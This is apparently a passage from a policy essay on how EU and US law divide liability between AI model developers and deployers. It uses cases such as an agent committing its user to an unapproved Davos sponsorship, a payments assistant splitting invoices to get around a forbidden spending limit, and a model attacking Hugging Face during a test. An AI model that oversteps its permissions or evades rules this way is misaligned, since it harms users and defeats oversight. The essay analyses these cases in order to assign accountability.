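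In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) proposes that courts rely mainly on the interaction log, a timestamped record of every input, output, tool call and change of state. One of Yao's cases comes from a *New York Times* report about a man who asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a 24,000 Swiss franc sponsorship (about $31,000). He said he couldn't pay it, and ended up paying nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

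For the step that caused the harm, Yao would have the court ask four questions:

- Did a person give the agent an overall goal?
- Does a chain of smaller goals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step?
- Was the step within the agent's stated abilities and permissions?
- Did the agent do something high-risk, such as make an irreversible payment, without asking for confirmation?

In the Davos case, the sponsorship was a means to the man's goal, but he had never approved it. Yao would look next at who had let the agent make large commitments without a spending cap or a confirmation step. The split payment case is similar. The assistant had a genuine goal, to pay invoices, but it pursued that goal by a forbidden route, and nobody was asked to confirm.

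This works better for deciding between a user and the companies than between the two companies. Yao says that the developer, the tool's provider or the deployer may be liable for a missing confirmation step, and the log doesn't show which of them should have added it. But the log can show what information the model had. If the scaffold gave each instalment to a separate worker without the invoice total, the model never had the information it needed. If the full invoice and the rule were both in the model's input, the case against the developer is stronger.

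Yao would require whichever company controls the recording to keep tamper-evident logs of prompts, tool calls, approvals, permissions and the state of the system. If logs are missing or suspiciously selective, the court could assume the missing records would have hurt that company's case, or make it prove it was not at fault. This would partly answer Ramakrishnan's worry about companies that avoid keeping records, because it would cover what their products do after release but would not make developers run tests they would rather not run. Detailed logs also contain clients' private information, so a duty to keep them needs limits on who can see them and how long companies store them.

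When the developer hosts the model, the record is split between the two companies. The developer can log the text that enters and leaves the model, but only the bookkeeping company knows whether a person approved the payment and what the bank did. When the bookkeeping company runs downloaded weights, it may have the only log, and it could be a defendant.

Other proposals try to use such evidence to divide the blame. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes a graph of how people, companies and AI systems influenced one another and the outcome. It would also treat the AI system's apparent goals, ability to predict consequences and safeguards as stand-ins for intent, foresight and care. The aim is to trace responsibility to developers, fine-tuners, deployers and users, since nobody can sue the AI itself. For the split payment, one line would run from the developer's training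 to the transfer requests and another from the bookkeeping company's payment tool to the bank. The graph could keep a court from overlooking a company, but somebody would still have to decide how much each line counts.

*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) divides the work on an AI system into layers of human intention: choosing what the model learns to optimise, training it, deploying it, giving it a request, and watching for harm afterwards. Each person or company would be responsible according to how specific its intentions were and how foreseeable the result was. This suits a chatbot whose maker deliberately trained it to keep people talking. It is less helpful for the split payment, where the most specific intention on record is the bookkeeping company's rule against it. Hilbert accepts that four problems remain: how to divide liability when many parties build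 one system, how to prove fault inside an opaque model, how to handle harms that appear only after deployment, and how to update remedies as quickly as the technology changes.

Identifying the cheapest cost avoider requires knowing what would have happened with a different precaution and what that precaution would have cost, but a log shows only what happened. An expert could estimate part of this by reprocessing the same invoice with a tool that keeps a running total, or with a better-trained model. This requires the log to record the exact model version and settings, and the developer of a hosted model to keep the old version after replacing it.

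## How does European law divide duties between the model and the system?

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, puts some duties on companies that supply models and others on companies that build or use certain systems. These duties apply before anyone suffers harm. The separate new Product Liability Directive covers compensation afterwards. Under the directive, a model can be a product in its own right or a component of another company's product.

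### The AI Act's two tiers

The first tier covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks competently and which other companies can build into many products. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rough test. A model normally counts if it can generate language or turn text into images or video, and its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps used to measure training compute. The provider is the company that develops the model, or pays someone else to develop it, and puts it on the EU market under the company's own name. Providers must document the model, give information about it to companies that want to build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material.

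Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. A provider can't avoid this classification by pointing to its safeguards, although they count towards its duty to reduce the risk.

Providers can use the voluntary 2025 Code of Practice to show that they meet these duties. Those that don't follow it must show compliance by other means and can expect more questions from regulators. For models with systemic risk, the Code asks providers to test with scaffolds and tools similar to those they expect people to use, so testing such a model only in conversation would not be enough. The Commission's guidelines also treat tools as relevant to what a model can do. A provider that disputes the systemic-risk label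 should report the model's expected tool use, among other things.

The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research or prototyping before release, so the internal prototype in OpenAI's July attack might have been outside the Act. But the Commission treats a model's life as starting with its main training run, which suggests that the safety duties also cover early tests of a model that the developer later releases.

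The second tier covers high-risk AI systems, which are classified more by their use than by their technology. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the high-risk uses. Systems built into certain regulated products, such as medical devices, can also be high-risk. The provider is the company that puts the system on the market or into service under its own name. Under the Act, a deployer is whoever uses the system professionally, even if another company built it. The bookkeeping company would be the provider of its payments assistant, and also a deployer if it ran the assistant itself.

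The duties for high-risk systems include risk management, data governance, human oversight and registration in an EU database, according to Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026). Providers must do most of the design work, while deployers must follow the provider's instructions and have competent people oversee the system.

The National Law Review's list does not include paying invoices, so the payments assistant is probably not high-risk. The bookkeeping company would have to support its staff's understanding of AI, but the high-risk rules would not require it to add up the payments on each invoice. A program that ranks job applicants is high-risk even if it can't make payments.

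The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It did not delay the duties on general-purpose models, as the law firm Steptoe points out. The main dates are now:

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Duties on providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then |
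| Commission's power to fine those providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

For another year, the developer of a model will have duties that regulators can enforce, but a company that uses the model to rank job applicants won't yet have the duties that apply to high-risk systems.

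The ban on sexual images, which took effect this week, applies whether the safeguards are in the model or in the software around it. A provider breaks the ban by supplying a system intended to make such images. A provider also breaks it by supplying a system without reasonable precautions if people can foreseeably and repeatedly make such images with it without significant technical changes. The regulation's introduction lists possible precautions both in the weights, such as data cleaning and refusal training, and outside them, such as prompt guardrails, output filters and abuse detection. What is reasonable depends partly on how the provider releases the system. For systems designed to make such images, the regulation also requires a way to collect and demonstrate consent, which has to be built into the software around the model.

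European law also divides supervision. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models and, with some exceptions, systems whose provider built the underlying model. National authorities supervise most other systems. If the developer ran the payments assistant itself, one regulator could examine both the model and the system, but there would usually be two regulators if a separate bookkeeping company ran it.

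### When does changing a model make a company its provider?

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines suggest treating the change as significant if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute.

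Suppose a developer trained a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The threshold for a company fine-tuning that model would be 10^25. Fine-tuning with 1% of the original compute would use 3 × 10^23, or 3% of the threshold. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold for a model with systemic risk becomes a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24, so in this example the company faces a stricter limit than it would if it knew the figure.

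The Commission reasons that a fixed amount of new training data takes more compute to process in a larger model, so a relative threshold treats large and small models alike. It also thinks the original developer can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the systemic risk. It accepts that few modifications currently reach the threshold but expects more to reach it later. A company whose modification reaches the threshold has to document only its own changes, unless the original model had systemic risk, in which case the company takes on the systemic-risk duties for the modified model.

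Prompts, tools and scaffolds don't change a model's weights, so they use no training compute, however many times a company runs the model. Yet prompts and tools can greatly change what a model does, as they did with gpt-oss-120b and Llama. The one-third threshold also misses fine-tuning that takes little compute but removes a model's refusals. The guidelines call the figure only "indicative", which leaves room to consider the effects of a smaller change. The European Commission's *General FAQ* is less flexible, and describes exceeding one third as the specific circumstance in which a modifier becomes a provider.

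There is good reason not to treat every company that writes a prompt as the provider of a model, since thousands of small companies would then have to document training they did not do. The Act's weakness is that it requires no comparable testing of the finished product unless its use is high-risk.

A company can also become a model's provider without changing the model, if it puts the model into a product sold in the EU and the developer has clearly excluded that market. When a customer fine-tunes a model through an API, it may be unclear whether the customer or the developer made the modification. The Commission suggests that control of the weights could be an important factor, which would favour holding the developer responsible when it hosts the model.

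Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, propose combining a compute threshold with "consequence scanning", a check on whether a change creates or increases risks. They rank modifications from prompts and simple settings, through document retrieval and fine-tuning, to distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one. In one example, a maintenance assistant retrieves outdated manuals and puts workers in danger. Nobody has trained anything, so the change would fall below a compute threshold, but consequence scanning could identify the risk.

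Hacker and Holweg also want two rounds of testing. The developer would test the original model on standard benchmarks, and the company that customised it would test its own version in the setting where people will use it. Keeping a copy of the original would let investigators check whether it produces the same harmful output. If the original behaves well under standard conditions, they think it reasonable to blame the customisation. But Llama would have passed a text-only test of the spending limit every time, and whichever company added a payment tool would then be blamed. If many customers add a payment tool, the standard conditions should include one.

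### When does changing a system make a company its provider?

The rule for high-risk systems has no compute threshold. *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* explains that another company takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

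*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the example of a company that connects to a general-purpose chat system through an API. The company's software sends the system a job description, a batch of CVs and a prompt, and gets back a ranked shortlist. The company hasn't trained a model, but it becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it chose a high-risk purpose. Writing a prompt can therefore trigger the second tier's duties, though it would almost never trigger those of the first tier.

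Purpose is harder to identify when a company gives all its employees a general assistant. Someone in the personnel department might use it to summarise CVs and then rank the candidates by hand. Schnurr thinks it is unclear whether this makes the company a provider, and warns that a low threshold would catch many ordinary users. An agent with access to the company's files might start doing high-risk work that nobody assigned to it. The rule fits this case badly because it depends on somebody having chosen the purpose. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that the Commission's draft guidelines extend the high-risk category to linked agents whose actions serve a high-risk purpose. That helps to classify the system but doesn't settle who gave it the purpose.

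Modifying one system can also affect others. Schnurr describes a hospital where one program estimates each patient's surgical risk, a second uses the score to advise on anaesthesia, and a third uses it to set the threshold for ward alarms. The first program's supplier recalibrates it on newer patients, as its approved plan allows. The scores now mean something slightly different, so the alarms may become less reliable even though nobody has changed the alarm program. Perhaps no single system has undergone a substantial modification, but the hospital's overall arrangement has changed. This is the problem safety engineers have in mind when they call safety an emergent property.

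The European Union's 2026 amendments set out in more detail the original supplier's duties to a new provider. The supplier must provide technical documentation, disclose "known limitations and failure modes" and, where relevant, give access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Companies that supply a model for a high-risk system must also agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access the provider needs. Regulators can fine companies that break these rules.

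Disclosure is therefore a duty here, whereas for American suppliers it is only a defence after an injury. But the payments assistant is probably not high-risk, so the bookkeeping company would have to rely on the more general information that providers of general-purpose models, except some open-source developers, must give to companies building on their models.

### The Product Liability Directive

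*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 8 December 2026. The 1985 directive still covers earlier products. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

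Software, including AI, now counts as a product under EU product liability rules. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) explains that this includes software people use online, but not genuine services. The institute would ask whether a company mainly gives customers software as a tool or uses the software to serve them. By that test, an assistant that clients operate would be a product, while a bookkeeping company that uses one to do its clients' books would be selling a service. The company might still be liable as the manufacturer of the software behind the service, but the EU's highest court has yet to settle this.

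A manufacturer can usually escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. It can't use this defence if the defect comes from software, or a lack of safety updates, still within its control. Being able to supply updates counts as control, so the developer of a hosted model plainly has it. Control is less clear for downloaded weights, because the developer can publish a better version but can't make anybody install it. *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU* (Bertuzzi, 2024) quotes a business lobbyist who objects that this idea of control ignores how software keeps developing and how much depends on the way people use it.

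A company that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it, becomes a manufacturer too. Unless product-safety rules set another threshold, a change is substantial if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and also changes the hazard, adds a new one or increases the risk. Even cheap fine-tuning could meet both conditions if it removes a model's refusals. The company is not liable for a defect in a part that its changes did not affect.

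Hacker and Holweg want every "new provider" under the AI Act to be a "new manufacturer" under the Directive. That could work with their own test, which considers risk. If courts used the one-third threshold instead, a company could remove a model's refusals using 1% of the original compute without becoming the modified model's manufacturer, though it would still be liable for any product it built. The Commission says its guidelines don't apply to liability, so courts are free to avoid this result.

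The Directive excludes free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. Giving software away doesn't by itself make the activity non-commercial. According to IAPP (2024), supplying software in exchange for personal data counts as commercial in some cases. A hobbyist who publishes weights is probably excluded, but a company that does so to attract customers to its paid services may not be. Anyone who builds those weights into a commercial product is liable for defects the weights cause in it. The AI Act separately exempts open-source developers from some documentation duties, but not for models with systemic risk.

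### How the European exemption differs from the American defence

The Directive makes the manufacturer of a defective component liable if the component made the finished product defective. But the component's manufacturer is exempt if it proves that the product's defect is "attributable to the design of that product" or to instructions from the product's manufacturer. This resembles the American component rule but differs in some important ways.

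| Element | American rule (section 5) | European Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Sound part | No liability unless the supplier substantially participated in a harmful integration | No liability as a component manufacturer |
| Defective part | Liable if the defect causes the harm | Liable if the part makes the product defective and causes the harm, unless the exemption applies |
| Fault in the finished product's design | Supplier of a sound part is liable only if it substantially participated | Supplier is exempt if it proves that the design is to blame |
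| Buyer's instructions | Making a part to the buyer's specifications is not participation | Supplier is exempt if it proves that the instructions are to blame |
| Supplier's help with the design | Can make even the supplier of a sound part liable | No separate test |

The lack of a participation test could benefit a developer whose engineers help a customer. But a court might still treat the developer as a manufacturer of the whole product if it did most of the work, or refuse to let it blame a design that its own engineers drew up.

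European law also gives more weight to foreseeable combinations of products than the court did in *O'Neil*, where foreseeing the danger was not enough for liability. Under the Directive, a court deciding whether a product is defective must consider its reasonably foreseeable use and the foreseeable effect of other products that people can be expected to use with it. A developer that advertises its model for use with tools could therefore find it hard to argue that a court should consider only the text the model produces.

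The exemption's wording does not settle cases where both companies are at fault. If a model breaks a spending limit and the payment tool doesn't enforce it, the product's defect comes partly from the model and partly from the product's design. The Directive does not specify whether "attributable" means wholly or partly attributable. Reading it as "partly" would let the developer of a faulty model avoid liability whenever its customer had left out a check.

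### The payments assistant and a hot tap

The client in the bookkeeping case would get nothing under the Directive. It compensates only people, not companies, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data. Property and data used only for work are excluded. The European Law Institute confirms that purely financial loss, such as that caused by flawed investment software, is not covered. The client would have to claim in contract or under national negligence law, both of which the Directive leaves in place. A breach of the AI Act could help show negligence, but the Act places few duties on the bookkeeping company.

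Suppose instead that another company uses the same weights in a home assistant that controls the hot water. Its prompt forbids temperatures above 50°C, but the company doesn't install a cut-off valve. The model exceeds the limit, and the water scalds a tenant.

The tenant could sue the company that built the assistant and would not have to prove carelessness. If the assistant obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, the court would presume that it was defective unless the company proved otherwise. The same presumption applies if a company refuses to disclose relevant evidence. These rules partly serve the same purpose as Ramakrishnan's proposed malfunction doctrine and make it riskier for a company to withhold its logs.

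The tenant could also sue the developer if the model itself was defective. The developer would blame the missing valve. If that argument failed, both companies would be liable, and the tenant could collect the full sum from either. Neither the other company's carelessness nor a contract would reduce what the developer owed the tenant.

The two companies would then have to divide the liability between them under national law. Bertuzzi warns that a small business could have to pay for a defect in a large company's model, particularly if the model's licence makes it waive the right to recover the money. The Directive expressly recognises such a waiver only where the supplier of the defective software is a small company, whereas here the supplier is a large one.

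### Google's AI Overviews

A company can also be liable for what its AI writes even if no one argues that the product is defective. In June 2026 a Munich court held Google liable for its AI Overviews, the summaries its search engine writes in response to a query. Google had argued that users can check the answers and know not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected this argument and treated the summaries as Google's own statements, "above all an expression of Google's business activities" (Schneier, *AI and Liability*, 2026).

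Google both developed the model and ran the search engine, so the court did not have to divide responsibility between two companies. But its reasoning depended on whose business the summaries belonged to. If a travel agency had published similar summaries using another company's model, that reasoning suggests the agency would be responsible.

Schneier and Nathan Sanders would apply the same idea to AI agents generally, treating them in law as agents of whoever deploys them. They cite an earlier case in which Air Canada was held responsible for a discount its chatbot had promised, although the airline claimed the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. If companies could avoid liability by replacing a person with an AI, they would have a strong incentive to do so. Schneier and Sanders also ask whether Visa, which is working with OpenAI on agents that make purchases, will take responsibility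 when one buys something its user doesn't want.

On this view, the bookkeeping company would be responsible for the split payment as if a clerk had made it. That rule is sensible for the client, who dealt with the company and may not know whose model it uses. It doesn't determine whether the company can recover the money from the developer. The comparison with a clerk is also imperfect, because a deployer normally can't retrain a hosted model as freely as an employer can retrain a clerk.

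The essay estimates that AI Overviews could produce 16,000 faulty summaries a second, based on an error rate of about 10% and more than 5 trillion searches a year. This assumes that every search produces a summary, so the real number is probably lower. Schneier and Sanders would welcome a ruling that forced Google to make such errors extremely rare.

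## Where do American statutes and bills place the duty?

American law has no counterpart to the two tiers of the European AI Act. State laws and bills in Congress use several triggers (the facts that bring a company under a rule). Some depend on a model's size and how much money its developer makes. Others depend on whether a product counts as an AI system, what each company did, or who was using the AI.

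Only two of the measures below are in force, both in California. New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027. Congress has passed none of the federal bills, and any still pending when its term ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse.

The Trump administration would rather rely on existing liability law than new rules. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, think this would work better. On October 9 the administration's AI task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm, but did not specify the consequences of failing to do so. Eastland adds that few precedents establish who pays when an agent goes wrong, partly because both the developer and the user shape what a model does.

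### Large models and large companies

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train frontier models. It defines these as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold for presuming systemic risk. Anyone who trains such a model must, when releasing it, publish a report that includes the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them.

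Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer, but the law gives injured customers no right to sue.

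New York's RAISE Act takes the same approach. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that made it similar to SB 53. It gives large developers 72 hours to report an incident and sets penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations.

The bookkeeping company would have no duties under either law. Even if it fine-tuned a downloaded frontier model, it would become a frontier developer in California only if it used more than 10^26 operations itself. It could meet Europe's one-third guideline with much less compute.

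These thresholds let a regulator identify the few companies involved before anything goes wrong, and small deployers don't need lawyers to find out whether the law covers them. The developer is also the only company that can test a model before release. But training compute is a poor measure of what a finished product can do, as OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b with and without tools showed. A dangerous modification of a smaller model and almost every ordinary accident would fall outside both laws. SB 53 did not even require OpenAI to report its models' attack on Hugging Face.

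Senate negotiators have discussed going further. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) reports that their proposal would give developers of the most advanced models a "duty of care" to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it considered unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. The commerce secretary might also be able to request proof that developers were taking reasonable steps, according to *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026).

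The name comes from negligence law, but a duty that a government department enforces before release differs from one that an injured person enforces afterwards. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) notes that the negotiators had published no text by mid-September, so it is unclear whether the proposal would let anybody sue for damages. The negotiators also disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Senator Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wants scientists at the national laboratories to test whether the most powerful models can help with cyberattacks and weapons.

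The proposal would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks, such as a model helping somebody design a nuclear or biological weapon. SB 53 and the RAISE Act would likely be among the laws blocked. A weakly enforced federal duty could therefore leave developers with fewer obligations than they have now.

*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that Senate talks on AI safety had stalled by the end of September. Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, said the committee could not take up a bill until after the November election. The Great American AI Act, a House discussion draft from June, takes an approach similar to that of the state laws. It would make large frontier developers publish and follow safety plans, report incidents and submit to outside audits, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's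 *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026).

### The AI system as a product

The *AI LEAD Act*, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would create a federal right to sue over harm from AI products. The legislation tracker BillTrack50 lists the bill's referral to the Senate Judiciary Committee that month as the last action.

The bill has no compute threshold. It covers any "artificial intelligence system", which it defines broadly enough to include most software that makes or supports predictions, recommendations or decisions. A developer is anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies such a system, and a deployer is anyone who uses or operates one.

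The developer would be liable for harm caused by a careless design, a careless failure to warn, or a product that did not meet an express promise. It would also be strictly liable for a defective product that was unreasonably dangerous in foreseeable use or misuse. The definition of "design" includes the choice of training data, testing, fine-tuning and "unexpected skills or behaviors", so a tendency to split payments could be part of a model's design even if nobody planned it. The client would usually have to prove that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. But a court could infer a defect from the kind of accident that defects ordinarily cause, much as Ramakrishnan proposes for malfunctions.

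A deployer would be liable as a developer if it intentionally misused the product or made a "substantial modification". A substantial modification is a deliberate change that the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated, and that alters the product's purpose, function, design or manner of use. A use the developer intended doesn't count, and if the developer never specified an intended use, the court would infer one from how and to whom the developer distributed the product. Connecting a payment tool to a model that can call tools and is for sale to all kinds of businesses would rarely qualify as a substantial modification.

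Under these definitions, the bookkeeping company's liability for the payments assistant depends on whether a court treats the model or the assistant as the product. If the model is the product, the company is only a deployer. Leaving out a running total is neither a modification nor a misuse, so the court would have to dismiss the company from the case on request, provided the model developer was in court and able to pay. The company that could have taken the cheapest precaution would then escape liability under the bill. If the assistant is the product, the bookkeeping company designed it and owes reasonable care as its developer.

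The second reading fits the word "designs" better and gives the company a reason to add the check. But the bill has no express rule for a product built on another company's product, which is the usual arrangement in this industry. Durbin and Hawley could fix this by treating the model and the finished system as separate products and making each company responsible for its own.

The bill counts financial injury as harm, which would remove one obstacle for the client who lost $2,000. However, it lets individuals, groups of individuals and attorneys general sue, but not companies. A corporate client might therefore still recover nothing, even though the titles of the relevant sections include "harm to business or consumer".

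If the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer can be liable to the same extent as the developer would have been. This protects injured people but could ruin a small firm that built on weights downloaded from a foreign laboratory. The firm could demand reimbursement from the developer, but that right helps little if the developer can't pay or won't appear in court. To reduce this problem, the bill requires foreign developers to appoint an agent in the United States who can receive lawsuits, though the agent can't make a foreign company pay.

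A broad definition of the product covers small models and dangerous combinations that a compute threshold would miss. But it also subjects a firm with three employees to the same rules as OpenAI, and the firm may have to go to court to learn whether it is a developer.

### Liability for what each party did

Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly caused harm can't argue that the AI did so autonomously. Neither the bookkeeping company nor the model developer could defend itself by saying that the assistant split the payment on its own.

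AB 316 removes a defense without creating a new duty. The client would still have to show negligence, a defect or some other ground for liability. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that somebody else was at fault. The developer could blame the missing running total, and the bookkeeping company could blame the model's training. The law works equally well for the model and the system because it does not specify how to divide fault between them.

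Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy have proposed dividing liability by conduct. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that their bill would make AI firms liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that the senators had introduced the bill by October 1 and that it provides for civil and criminal liability for hacking incidents. It would therefore not cover the split payment.

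This approach gives each party a reason to be careful about its own decisions. A developer would answer for training an agent that readily breaks into other companies' computers, and a user for running it without restrictions. But recklessness is harder to prove than negligence. In tort law it usually means going ahead despite a serious risk that the person knew about or that was obvious from what the person knew. If the bill uses the word in that sense, a developer that avoided testing would be harder to hold liable than one that tested, found the problem and released the model anyway. That would give developers an even stronger incentive not to investigate than negligence law does.

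At a Senate hearing on September 30, Georgetown University law professor Paul Ohm encouraged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable. Roll Call reports that Ohm also thought state tort law and the federal ban on unfair and deceptive trade practices could already support civil cases. He was less confident about criminal law, because hacking statutes can require proof of intent and their drafters had human offenders in mind.

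Under strict liability, victims would not have to prove what a developer knew or how carefully it tested. This suits an incident such as the July attack, in which one company controlled every layer. It is less suitable if liability falls only on a developer that shares control with thousands of deployers. In the example of the thousand payment assistants, the deployers would then have no financial reason to add the $1,000 check. Ohm's proposal would work better for those products if deployers remained liable for their own carelessness.

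A week after the hearing, Representative Lori Trahan put out a draft bill for discussion, the CLAIM Act, whose name is short for Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct. It would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). That would help a company like Hugging Face, which had no contract with OpenAI covering the test that led to the attack.

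The announcement, which Targeted News Service carried, describes the draft as holding developers accountable for harm caused by "their agents". When one company trains the model and another builds the agent, the final wording will have to make clear whose agent it is. The payments assistant is the bookkeeping company's agent in the ordinary sense, but most people would call the company that trained the model the AI developer.

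Another discussion draft, the Trump America AI Act, which circulated in March, would require both developers and deployers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). Putting the duty on both avoids choosing one company in advance. But a developer can foresee in general terms that customers will connect its model to bank accounts, and a court would have to decide how specific that foresight must be.

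The RISE Act of 2025, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced that June, would shield AI developers from civil liability for errors when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses their product to serve a client. In return, developers would have to publish information about the model, including the instructions that shape its behaviour, and tell professionals about its known failures. NBC News quotes Lummis as saying that professionals are "ultimately responsible for the advice and decisions they make". The shield would not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct.

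The reasoning resembles the learned-intermediary rule for prescription drugs. A doctor who asks a model for possible diagnoses can compare the answer with the patient's symptoms before acting. The argument is weaker for an agent that acts before the professional sees anything. If the bookkeeping company were a licensed accountancy firm, the bill might protect the developer from a claim over the split payment, even though no accountant had reviewed the payment. Most bookkeepers don't need a licence, so the same failure with the same weights could have different legal consequences depending on who ran the assistant. The required disclosures might still help everyone, including unlicensed deployers.

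### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce the risks of powerful technologies, wrote the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* as a template for state legislatures. It has no legal force unless a state adopts it. The act would classify frontier models as products under state law and their developers as manufacturers.

The summary published with the bill, the Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), supports this by arguing that frontier developers alone control their models' training data, design and testing, yet often use contracts to push liability onto smaller companies that have little ability to test or fix the model. The bill would make it impossible to enforce a clause requiring such a company to cover the developer's liability under the Act, so the developer could not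 make the bookkeeping company pay in its place.

The bill's text is much broader than the summary, which describes the bill as covering only models trained with 10^26 FLOP and not startups or university researchers. The text defines a frontier model as one that can work in at least two areas, such as language and planning, and could cause death, substantial injury, severe psychological harm or serious disruption of critical infrastructure if it ran without meaningful human control. This definition has no compute threshold. A frontier developer is anyone who passes the compute threshold or who "develops, maintains, or controls" such a model.

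A small chatbot company might qualify as a frontier developer because its model could do severe psychological harm. A court could also decide that a company running downloaded weights on its own servers "controls" the model, which would make some deployers frontier developers. If the Future of Life Institute wants the coverage its summary describes, it should require the compute threshold in both definitions.

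The summary also describes liability as falling only on frontier developers, although its list of key provisions includes joint liability for distributors and deployers. Under the bill, anyone in the chain can be jointly and severally liable if the model was defective and their conduct was a proximate cause of the harm, meaning one connected closely enough for the law to count it. A solvent bookkeeping company might therefore have to pay the full damages. The AI LEAD Act's dismissal rule would protect small deployers better in an ordinary case, but not when the developer has disappeared.

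Under the bill, a court deciding whether a model is defective would consider how people could monitor, approve or stop its actions, and how thoroughly the developer had tested it. Some of these protections are part of the deployed system. For example, a person can approve each payment only if the software pauses before sending it. The duty starts with the model, but the court would also have to consider the conditions in which people use it. The bill also lists retesting after a change in "deployment configuration", but a developer can't retest for a change it doesn't know about.

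The bill would require developers to keep records of testing and incidents for six years. If relevant records were missing, a court could assume they were unfavourable to the developer. Developers would therefore have less to gain from ignorance than they do under ordinary tort law. Like AB 316, the bill rules out the defence that a model acted autonomously. It also rules out the defence that the model acted "unexpectedly or contrary to its design".

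### Would a prompt, tool or scaffold transfer responsibility?

The developer no longer counts as the manufacturer if another company made a "substantial alteration" that was the proximate cause of the harm. The alteration must materially change the model's capabilities, behaviour or risks in a way that the developer could not reasonably have foreseen at release or at the last update. The developer must prove both that the alteration was made and that it caused the harm in this sense.

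The bill excludes routine fine-tuning, prompt engineering, retrieval, ordinary prompt configuration and any deployment within the limits in the developer's documentation. It also excludes changes that the developer knew, or should have known, the release would make possible. It does not name tools or scaffolds.

| Deployer's change | Named in the exclusions? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| New system prompt | Yes | Not a substantial alteration |
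| Retrieval from a database | Yes | Not a substantial alteration |
| Training on old invoices | Yes, if routine | Probably not |
| Payment tool | No | Probably not, if the developer supports tool use |
| Common scaffold | No | Probably not |
| Unusual scaffold with surprising effects | No | Possible, but hard to prove |
| Fine-tuning that removes refusals from downloaded weights | Only indirectly | Probably not, since the release made it possible |

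The exclusion applies most clearly to prompts, however much they change the model's behaviour. If a court reads the word "routine" at the start of the list as limiting every item, though, an extreme prompt might count as an alteration. There is a good argument for excluding prompts, because developers sell models that are meant to follow them and can test how those models respond to bad ones.

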